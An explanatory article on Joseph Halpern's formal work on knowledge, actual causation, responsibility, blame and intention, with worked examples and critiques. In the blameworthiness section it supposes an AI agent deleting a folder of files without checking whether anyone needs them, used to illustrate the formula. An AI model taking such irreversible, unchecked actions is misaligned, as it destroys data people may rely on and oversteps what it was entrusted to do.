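# Joseph Halpern on causality, responsibility and blame, and their use for AI

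## Who was Joseph Halpern, and how did Halpern model knowledge and causes?

Joseph Halpern (1953–2026) was an Israeli-American computer scientist who gave mathematical definitions of knowledge, causation and blame. Courts and accident investigators often have to decide which of the many events before a harm caused it, and how much each person involved should answer for. Halpern's work on causation, which he began with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, addresses this problem. Researchers have since used his definitions to explain the decisions of AI systems and to trace their failures. The definitions build on two simpler models, one of what an agent knows and one of how events depend on each other.

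Halpern studied mathematics at the University of Toronto, ran the mathematics department of a secondary school in Ghana for two years, and received a doctorate from Harvard in 1981. According to the University of Toronto's *Dr. Joseph Halpern*, he worked at IBM's Almaden Research Center from 1982 to 1996. He then worked at Cornell University until his death on 13 February 2026, aged 72. The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026) reports that he liked to describe himself as someone with a doctorate in mathematics who called himself a computer scientist and had once lectured economists on a subject that mostly philosophers study.

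His three books are *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995, with Ronald Fagin, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi), *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2003) and *Actual Causality* (2016). A paper he wrote with Moses, a former student, won the Gödel Prize for theoretical computer science in 1997 and the Dijkstra Prize for distributed computing in 2009, according to the blog tribute *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026).

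Halpern also had a formal tie to AI safety. In 2016 he and his Cornell colleague Bart Selman became co-principal investigators of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell led at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI describes its aim as AI with "provably beneficial behavior", and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. Steele (2016), in *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*, reported what Halpern thought he could contribute. Halpern pointed out that people are usually unsure what their decisions will lead to. In the trolley problem, where pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, he wanted to know how many people might really die in the crash and how seriously the man on the tracks would be injured. He saw data as part of the answer, since a machine with enough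 data can estimate the probabilities well. These remarks don't mention causation or blame, and neither does Open Philanthropy's list of topics for the center, so the case for using his causal work in AI has to rest on the definitions themselves.

### Knowledge and possible situations

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), the paper that won both prizes, took an informal way of speaking among computer network designers and gave it an exact meaning. Designers say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" the packet has arrived and can throw away its copy, but their formal proofs left such talk out.

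An agent, which may be a person or a processor, cannot distinguish two possible situations of a system if it has the same information in both. It knows a fact if and only if the fact holds in every possible situation that it cannot distinguish from the real one. For example, a sender waiting for an acknowledgement does not know that its packet arrived, because its information also fits a situation in which the network lost the packet. The acknowledgement rules out that situation, so the sender then knows that the packet arrived.

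The muddy children puzzle shows how useful this simple definition is. In a group of children, some have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time.

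Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, are both muddy. There are four possible situations: both are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. Alice sees mud on Bob, so she cannot distinguish "both" from "only Bob". Bob cannot distinguish "both" from "only Alice". The father's announcement rules out "neither". When he first asks his question, each child still considers two situations possible and answers no. But if only Bob had been muddy, he would have seen that Alice was clean, concluded that he was muddy, and answered yes. His "no" therefore rules out "only Bob", and hers rules out "only Alice". When the father asks again, both answer yes.

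Three muddy children start with eight possible situations and need one more round:

| Event | Situations it rules out | Situations left |
|---|---|---|
| Father's announcement | nobody muddy (1) | 7 |
| All answer no to the first question | exactly one child muddy (3) | 4 |
| All answer no to the second question | exactly two children muddy (3) | 1 |

At the third question all three answer yes. In general, *k* muddy children answer yes at question number *k*.

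The father told the children something they could already see, yet Halpern and Moses proved that without his announcement no child would ever answer yes, however often he asked. Before he speaks, Alice knows that somebody is muddy, but she does not know that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean. Without the announcement, Bob would answer no even if he were the only muddy child, since he could not rule out that neither of them was muddy. His "no" would therefore give Alice no information.

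Halpern and Moses measured this gap in levels. Let *m* be the fact that somebody is muddy. Write E(*m*) for "everyone knows *m*", E²(*m*) for "everyone knows that everyone knows *m*", and so on. The fact is *common knowledge* if every level holds:

C(*m*) = E(*m*) and E²(*m*) and E³(*m*), and so on without end.

With two muddy children, E(*m*) holds before the announcement but E²(*m*) does not. With three, E²(*m*) holds but E³(*m*) does not. The children are always one level short of what they need, and a public announcement supplies all the levels at once. It would not have helped if the father had secretly told each child the same thing.

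Common knowledge is very hard to get by sending messages. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals, A and B, win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger the enemy may catch. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge. After A's first message, B has the plan. After B's reply, A knows that B has it, and after A's next message, B knows that A knows. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that no number of successful deliveries can produce that common knowledge.

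Even a message that is sure to arrive may not create common knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, imagined a channel that always delivers within a nanosecond, though the exact delay is slightly uncertain. If Alice's message does not state when she sent it, each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another nanosecond. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it. If the two share a clock and Alice writes the time on the message, they have common knowledge as soon as the nanosecond is up.

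Blame depends on what people knew when they acted, so it relies on the same model. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gave the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but perhaps nobody should blame the doctor if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Halpern added that what the doctor should have known may matter more in law than what the doctor knew. In the model, this means replacing the set of situations the doctor considered possible with the smaller set that a properly informed doctor would have considered, which excludes those in which the drug is safe. His later measure of blame assigns probabilities to the situations in such a set.

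Under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, whether or not it has worked it out. A doctor who had every relevant fact on file but never put them together would count as having known about the danger. This describes human minds poorly, but it is fairly close to what a court means by "should have known". Halpern and Moses did not think any single definition of knowledge was correct for every purpose.

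### Causal models

In the doctor's case, the treatment was assumed to have caused the death. To explain what "caused" means, Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, first separated two kinds of causal claim. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general law, of the kind scientists look for. The claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year is about an *actual cause*, meaning a particular event that brought about a particular outcome. The law can be true while the claim about David is false, if something else caused his cancer. Halpern needed to define the second kind of claim, which is also the kind that courts and accident investigators mostly need.

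He stated such claims inside a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each variable from the others. His standard example is a forest fire, with three variables that take the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: L for lightning, MD for a match that an arsonist drops, and FF for the fire. Background variables, here U₁ and U₂, stand for whatever makes lightning strike and arsonists drop matches. The first two equations are simple:

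- L = U₁
- MD = U₂

The third depends on the forest, and Halpern used two versions:

- **Both needed:** FF = min(L, MD). The fire takes the smaller of the two values, so it starts only if lightning strikes and the match drops. Perhaps the wood is wet.
- **Either suffices:** FF = max(L, MD). The fire takes the larger value, so one source is enough.

The equals sign works as it does in a computer program, where the right-hand side sets the value of the left. A fire started by a volcano therefore does not make lightning strike. Halpern thought the direction of causation arguably comes from this one-way reading.

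The values of the background variables are the *context*. Halpern kept to models without loops, in which the context and the equations together determine everything that happens. In the context (1, 1), the lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match, and the forest burns in both versions.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides its equation. To ask what would have happened without the match, replace MD = U₂ with MD = 0 and leave the other equations alone. The lightning still strikes, because nothing in its equation has changed. In the context (1, 1) the possible interventions give:

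| Intervention | Fire if both needed | Fire if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| No match (MD set to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| No lightning (L set to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Neither (both set to 0) | 0 | 0 |

Lightning does not always start a fire. Halpern kept the equations deterministic, because adding probabilities to them would have made the definitions much more complicated. He put the uncertainty into the context, which can include the dryness of the wood or the amount of undergrowth. This also connects his work on causes to his work on knowledge, because somebody who is unsure of the facts is unsure which context or model is the real one, and can assign a probability to each.

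Halpern defined causes using a model that already contains causal relationships, which may look circular. He replied that the equations describe only the effects of interventions, on which people usually agree, and leave open which event was the actual cause. That seems right for the forest fire, where two people can accept every entry in the table and still disagree about whether the arsonist caused the fire.

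The choice of variables matters more. Only variables outside the background can be causes, so a model that treats oxygen as background can never count oxygen as a cause of the fire. Lawyers draw a similar line between causes and mere conditions. A modeler might well want to take oxygen out of the background for a fire on Mount Everest. If a model of somebody's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, no definition of causation will identify smoking as a cause in that model. Halpern regarded this dependence on the model as a merit because it turns disagreements about causes into disagreements about which model better fits the world. He acknowledged that his formalism has no method for settling those disagreements.

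### The but-for test

The usual legal test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test can affect the length of a prison sentence. Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who took it along with several other drugs and died. Federal law set a twenty-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. Scalia (2014), writing for the Supreme Court in *Burrage v. United States*, held that the phrase required a but-for cause, so contributing was not enough. He argued by analogy that a first-inning home run explains a 1–0 baseball win, but nobody would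 say that a 5–2 win resulted from it.

The but-for test is vague about what replaces the act when it is taken away, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowns for lack of one. The alternative could be an intact life preserver, or one that heavy seas destroyed anyway. A causal model makes that choice explicit, because an intervention must set a variable to a specific value. In Halpern's version of the test, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and an intervention could set the event's variable to some other value under which the outcome does not occur.

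The but-for test gives a sensible answer for the forest fire when the fire needs both the match and the lightning. Removing either one prevents the fire, so each is a but-for cause, and an outcome can have several such causes.

When either the match or the lightning is enough to start the fire, the forest burns unless both are removed. Neither event on its own is therefore a but-for cause, even though the forest burned and nothing else in the model could have started the fire.

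Courts do not accept that result. If two people set fires that merge, and either fire would have destroyed the house, both people are liable. A lone arsonist is almost always liable even if the other fire had a natural source. Scalia acknowledged a special rule for such cases, giving the example of a victim who is fatally stabbed by one attacker and fatally shot by another at the same moment. He did not have to rule on it because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. American tort lawyers tried a different test, which asks whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this test circular and vague, since it gets these cases right mostly by leaving them to the judge's intuition. Halpern and Pearl wanted one rule to cover both versions of the fire. Under their definition, the match and the lightning each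 count as a cause, or at least as part of one, even when either would have been enough.

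## When does one event count as the actual cause of another?

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test, but they asked what would have happened without an event if certain other facts had stayed in place. They published this Halpern–Pearl (HP) definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern published a modified version in 2015, the simplest of the three and the one he preferred.

### The 2015 definition

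The definition applies to a causal model M in a context u. The candidate cause X = x can be one event or several taken together, and φ stands for the outcome. Square brackets mark an intervention, ⊨ means "makes it true that", and ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur. For Halpern, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
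- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Changing the cause removes the outcome, while the variables in W stay frozen at their actual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Nothing in the cause is superfluous.

If W is empty, AC2 is the same as the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 rules out causes that include unnecessary parts. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" does not count as another cause.

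In the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start, neither is a but-for cause, and holding one at its actual value doesn't make the other a cause. Removing both prevents the fire, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern thought that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause. If the fire instead needs both to start, each is a cause by itself.

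### Suzy and Billy

The standard test for any definition of actual cause is a story that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not. The but-for test fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it.

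A simple model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). This is the same equation as for the fire that either source could start. Nothing in the model records whose rock arrived first, so no definition could use it to tell Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl added a variable for each rock hitting the intact bottle, SH for Suzy's and BH for Billy's:

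- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both children throw, SH = 1 and BH = 0. The test then runs as follows:

| Change | Frozen | SH | BH | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1 | 0 | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | Nothing | 0 | 1 | Shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | BH at 0 | 0 | 0 | Survives |
| Billy does not throw | Any variables | 1 | 0 | Shatters |

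The third row shows why Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without her throw. Showing that Billy's throw is a cause in the same way would require freezing SH at 0, but its actual value is 1 because Suzy's rock hit. Billy's throw is not part of a cause either. Removing both throws saves the bottle, but Suzy's throw passes the test alone, so the pair fails AC3.

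Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, defended freezing facts with a different example, a loan application. An applicant's gender might affect the decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. An analyst can isolate the effect through salary by changing the gender while freezing the perceived reliability.

### What the earlier versions allowed

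The 2001 version let the analyst give other variables values they never had. For example, the analyst could suppose that lightning did not strike. The fire then depends on the match, so the match is a cause in its own right. By the same reasoning, so is the lightning.

That freedom would also make Billy's throw a cause, since whether the bottle shatters depends on his throw if Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a requirement that when the candidate cause is restored, the outcome must still occur even if the analyst resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Suppose that Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0. The bottle survives, so Billy's throw does not meet the requirement and is not a cause.

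In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 version of the definition. A loads a gun for B, who does not shoot. C then loads and fires another gun, killing a prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in an imagined case where B shoots and C does not. The 2005 version also requires that the outcome still occur when the cause is present and only some of the imagined changes are made. If A loads and C holds fire but B does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

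In one later counterexample, by Brad Weslake, a lamp lights if at least two of three switches match, and each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on. A's position seems irrelevant, but the 2005 version counts it as a cause because the lamp would depend on A's position if B were at 1. The 2015 version doesn't allow B to be moved to a position it never had, so it doesn't count A's position as a cause.

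Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is also a cause under both older versions. But a cause under the older versions need not be part of a cause under the 2015 version, as the lamp example shows.

| Version | Values the test may give other variables | Fire that either source could start | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any, if the outcome survives resetting the rest | Match and lightning are each a cause | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
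| 2005 | Any, if the outcome also survives undoing some changes | Match and lightning are each a cause | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | Actual values only | The two together are a cause | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The last column measures how hard it is to decide whether something is a cause. Under the 2015 version, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of variables to freeze by running the equations, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added variable. For a cause made of several events, the computer must also establish that no smaller part of it would suffice, which raises the problem's complexity to D₁ᴾ. The older versions are harder because even checking one proposal can mean trying a huge number of resets. Causes are always single events under the 2001 version but not under the 2005 version, so of these two, only the 2005 version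 requires extra work for AC3.

Philosophers' examples have a handful of variables, but Halpern noted in the lecture slides *Actual Causality: A Survey* that applications in computer science often have hundreds. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ sets to consider. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) therefore offers approximate algorithms with adjustable precision.

### Normality

A camper drops a match and a forest burns. If the model has a variable for oxygen, removing the oxygen prevents the fire, so oxygen is a but-for cause and satisfies all three versions of the definition. Few people would call it a cause. The modeler could treat oxygen as a background condition instead, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) discusses a case where that kind of fix is not enough.

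An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and this equation has the same form as the one for the fire that either source could start. Any definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the antidote as it treats the match.

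Halpern's solution was to rank possible situations by how normal they are. He drew on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they change its unusual features more readily than its routine ones. Showing that something is a cause requires a *witness*, an imagined situation in which the outcome does not occur. Halpern required the witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened. Oxygen no longer counts as a cause of a forest fire, because a forest without oxygen is far less normal than one with it. A camper's dropped match still counts, because it is normal for a camper not to drop one.

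The bodyguard is harder to exclude as a cause. The witness is the situation where the coffee has poison and no antidote, and Halpern concluded that this was less normal than the actual situation, where it has only the antidote. But his example ranking put the two situations on the same level, and his rule accepted ties, so the antidote remains a cause under that ranking. By 2015 he described the two situations as arguably incomparable, which excludes the antidote as a cause.

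The rule also removes some causes that people want to keep. Under it, a gardener who waters her plants every day does not cause their survival, because neglecting them would be less normal. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) instead used normality to compare causes, ranking a cause as better if its witness is more normal. Halpern's slides illustrate this with an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. An assistant, who is allowed to take pens, and a professor, who is not, each take one, and the receptionist runs out. Both are but-for causes, but most people name the professor. The witness in which the professor follows the rule is more normal than the one in which the assistant goes without a pen.

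"Normal" here can mean frequent, typical, permitted or morally required. Halpern accepted that the ranking is subjective and called it "something that lawyers can argue over".

### The obedient gang

Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, sharply criticized the 2016 book in *Joseph Y. Halpern's Actual Causality*. They imagined a gang leader who orders his gang to join him in killing someone. The gang members always obey, they all shoot at the same time as the leader, and any one of the shots would have been fatal.

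With one henchman, their model has two equations. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does (HS = GS), and the enemy dies if either shoots (ED = max(GS, HS)). Under the 2015 version:

- If the leader does not shoot, neither does the henchman, and the victim lives. The leader is a but-for cause.
- If only the henchman holds fire, the leader's bullet still kills. The henchman alone is not a cause.
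- If both hold fire, the victim lives, but changing the leader's act was already enough. AC3 rejects the pair.

The henchman is therefore not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour called this "a morally intolerable result". They calculated that even if the henchman's obedience is only probable, the probability that the henchman is a cause is still zero. They agreed that the verdict suits machines, because if one stuck component makes another fail, an engineer should replace the first. Halpern told them privately that he accepted the verdict for this causal structure.

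The older versions do count the henchman as a cause. If the leader does not shoot, whether the victim dies depends on whether the henchman shoots. Restoring the leader's shot does not save the victim, so the extra requirements hold too. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, confirmed that of the three HP versions, only the 2015 one does not count him as a cause.

A closely related case suggests a better defense than Halpern's. *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (2016) describes a firing squad in which a captain gives an order and two riflemen shoot. Under the 2015 version, the captain's order is one cause and the two shots together are another. In Rosenberg and Glymour's example, the gang leader both gives an order and shoots, but their model has only one variable for both acts. If the order gets its own variable, and both men shoot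 because of it, removing either shot leaves the other. The two shots together are then a cause, and the henchman's shot is part of it.

This model seems more faithful to the story, which contains a separate order. Still, it is uncomfortable that a killer's causal role depends on whether the modeler uses one variable or two. And if the gang takes the leader's own move as its signal, there is no separate order to model, and the henchman again does not count as a cause.

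Beckers preferred a different definition. Roughly, an event is a cause if it was enough to guarantee the outcome, perhaps together with other actual events, and some alternative to it would not have been enough. The henchman's shot guarantees the death and holding fire does not, so the shot is a cause in either model.

Beckers also showed that under the 2015 version, whether A's loading of the gun counts as part of a cause can change even when A, B and C do exactly the same things. Suppose B shoots this time, along with C. A's loading is part of a cause if B and C act independently or if C shoots only because B does, but not if B shoots only because C does. Under Beckers's definition, A's loading is a cause in all three cases.

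Researchers still disagree about the gang example. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats it as a counterexample to the HP definition and uses a rival definition. The method in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) identifies only the leader as a cause. That paper describes its result as agreeing with Rosenberg and Glymour, but they wanted to reject any theory that produced it.

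### Does normality lose Suzy?

Rosenberg and Glymour also argued that taking normality into account undermines the definition's best-known success. The witness for Suzy's throw being a cause is a situation in which she does not throw and Billy throws but misses. Billy is supposed to have perfect aim, so this looks less normal than what happened. If it is, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause, and the two throws together become the cause instead, because the situation in which nobody throws is normal enough.

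Halpern raised this problem in the book and answered that the witness "does not seem so abnormal", even if it is abnormal for Billy to miss. Rosenberg and Glymour parodied this answer as "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p".

He also tried comparing whole sets of situations, so that situations where Billy does not throw could support the case for Suzy as a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour calculated that this works only if Billy probably would not have thrown or is a poor shot. For another example, Halpern counted how many interventions each witness needs. But freezing a variable counts as an intervention, so a witness does worse the more it agrees with what actually happened.

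This objection is harder to answer than the gang example. The older versions avoid it because they can use the situation in which neither child throws as the witness for Suzy. Billy did throw, so the restriction that solved the lamp example forces anyone using the 2015 version to imagine him missing. Without normality, that version correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but it also counts oxygen as one. Adding normality can exclude oxygen, but then whether Suzy's throw counts depends on how strange one finds Billy's miss.

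Rosenberg and Glymour concluded that the 2015 definition was clean but failed as a general tool, and they hoped courts would never use it. But they admired the book's range of examples and thought the book deserved to become "a standard but not an icon".

### Choosing a model

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation was the right one, and that the best one could hope for was to show that a definition was useful. The many counterexamples in the literature support his caution.

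Halpern was more confident about the definition's dependence on the model, which *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) calls "a feature of our model, not a bug". His slides give the example of a traffic accident that an engineer blames on the road design, a mechanic on the brakes, a sociologist on the nearby pub, and a psychologist on the driver's depression. All four answers are reasonable, and they differ in what they treat as background.

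Some choices of model are harder to defend. In the example of the fire that either source could start, we could add a variable for whether the match alone started it. Its actual value is 0, because lightning struck too. If the variable is frozen at 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the arsonist is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern thought this was right, since someone using such a model is interested only in whether lightning was responsible. But a variable for whether lightning alone started the fire would make the arsonist the only cause. Opposing lawyers could each choose the variable that suited them, and both models would describe the fire correctly. *Actual Causality* devotes a chapter to building models, but the definition itself doesn't determine which of these two to use.

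### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the HP definitions as still the most influential account of actual causation. It reviews four competing forms of AC2: the three HP versions and one by Beckers.

Halpern and Pass extended the 2015 version beyond causal models. In their definition, A is a cause of B if both are true and, for some fact C, B would not have happened if C had held without A. As before, A must contain nothing superfluous. The definition works with any theory of what would have happened otherwise, including the philosophers' approach of looking at the most similar possible world. Unlike the HP definition, it allows beliefs and "either–or" statements to be causes.

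The analyst must still limit which facts can serve as C. For example, "at least one of the two rocks did not hit" is true because Billy's did not, and Halpern and Pass showed that holding this fact fixed can make Billy a cause again. If C can be any "either–or" statement, everything true becomes a cause of the outcome.

In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the older HP definition, his running away is a cause because he could have prevented the explosion by entering the right code. Under a restricted form of the new definition, the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. Running away was then a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't, which seems more sensible. But Halpern and Pass admitted that for a one-digit code the HP definition arguably gives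 the better answer.

Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, addressed a different problem, that many outcomes build up gradually. In their simplified nuclear plant, the core heats by 35 degrees a second if a pipe ruptures, 55 if the cooling system fails, and 100 if both happen. The temperature can therefore pass a danger level when no action is occurring. They used a timed sequence of actions instead of a causal model, and gave two definitions of the primary cause that they proved equivalent. They checked the result with their own modified but-for test, in which the outcome should no longer follow after they remove the cause and any actions that would otherwise have taken its place.

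## How much responsibility or blame does an agent bear?

The HP definition only sorts events into causes and non-causes. Under its 2001 version, each vote for the winner of an election is a cause of the win, whether the margin was a landslide or a single vote. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure that would distinguish these cases.

### Degree of responsibility

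They defined the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the act. An act that did not cause the outcome gets 0.

Suppose a candidate wins 6–5. Any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one more switch would change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree is 1/501.

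These degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so a court could not use them directly to split damages. They add up to 6 when the vote is 6–5 and to 11/6 when it is 11–0. A degree of 1 means that the outcome depended on the act, which can be true of several people at once.

The measure also depends on which imagined situations the modeler allows. Suzy's throw has degree 1 if the modeler can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, because this does not count as a change. If the modeler considers it too strange for Billy to throw and miss, they have to suppose that Billy did not throw. That counts as one change, so Suzy's degree drops to 1/2.

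### Degree of blame

Degree of responsibility is defined assuming the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern base degree of blame on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one.

In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One marksman has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman who fired the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. Before firing, each thought there was a 1/10 chance that he had the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks could have degree of responsibility 1 and degree of blame 0.

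The average can also mix several degrees. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations equally likely before she throws:

| Situation | Suzy's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| The bottle is already broken | 0 |
| Both rocks will hit at the same moment | 1/2 |
| Her rock will hit before Billy's | 1 |
| Billy will not throw | 1 |

Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

The degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. A doctor who unknowingly gave a patient a fatal drug has degree of blame 0 by the doctor's own beliefs at the time. The degree is high by the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the warnings in the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. It is different again by the doctor's beliefs after the death, since by then the drug looks like a more probable cause. Chockler and Halpern noted that different legal theories have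 treated each of these sets of beliefs as relevant. The formula works with any of them, so whoever applies it must choose which to use.

### Blameworthiness

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. They thought President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But to judge whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible, one would also need to know what else he could have done and what would have followed if he had.

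Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, brought in both. Their degree of blameworthiness compares the act a with an alternative a′:

δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N

- δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under a than under a′. It is 0 if a′ was no better.
- The extra cost is how much more a′ would have cost the agent than a, in effort, time, danger or distress. It is 0 if a′ was no costlier.
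- N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the cost matters.

The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. Cost matters because people do not usually blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

For example, suppose an AI agent deletes a folder of files without checking whether anyone needs them. The chance of losing important data is 0.30. It would have been 0.05 if the agent had checked first, and 0 if it had kept everything. Let N be 10, and suppose that deleting without a check costs nothing:

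| Alternative | δ | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then delete | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
| Keep everything | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.20. If N were 100, cost would hardly matter. The value for checking would be 0.245 and for keeping everything 0.282, so the agent's main fault would be deleting anything at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expected N to vary with the situation and called the choice of N somewhat subjective.

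Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. In one example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would cut one person's chance of dying to 0.2, but the other five would die anyway. An agent who doesn't pull it is blameworthy for that one person's death but not for the other five.

The blameworthiness score doesn't depend on whether the harm happens, so the AI agent scores 0.20 even if nobody needed the files. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treated blameworthiness as one of three components of moral responsibility, along with actual cause and intention. They gave no formula for combining the three.

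### Intention

In the lever version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Pulling the lever raises the man's chance of dying from 0 to 1, so under the formula, whoever pulls it is highly blameworthy for his death. Most people still think it reasonable to pull the lever, and they see the death as a side effect.

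Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner started from the idea that an agent intends to affect an outcome if the agent would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. They test this by holding the outcome fixed at the value the act would give it and checking whether some other action would then suit the agent at least as well. If so, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome.

They refined the test to handle two cases. In the first, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if Rufus were going to die anyway, so the test uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together remove his motive if they were going to happen anyway. In the second, a surgeon performs a risky cancer operation and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death, because an agent intends the outcome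 it likes best among those it thought possible.

In the trolley case, if the five would survive whatever the agent did, the agent would have no reason to pull the lever, so the agent intended to save them. If instead the man on the side track would die whatever the agent did, the five would still be in danger and the agent would still pull the lever, so the agent did not intend his death.

In the *loop* variant, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less acceptable here. Under the formal test, the answer depends on the variables:

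- **"The trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables.** The collision causes both the death and the stop. Fixing the death alone leaves the five in danger, while fixing the collision saves them. The agent intended to hit the man but not to kill him.
- **The model has only "the man dies", and his death stops the trolley.** Fixing the death now saves the five, so the agent intended to kill him.

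Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought the second model suited an agent who could not imagine hitting the man without killing him. On that reading, the choice of variables is a claim about how the agent saw the situation, which evidence could support or undermine.

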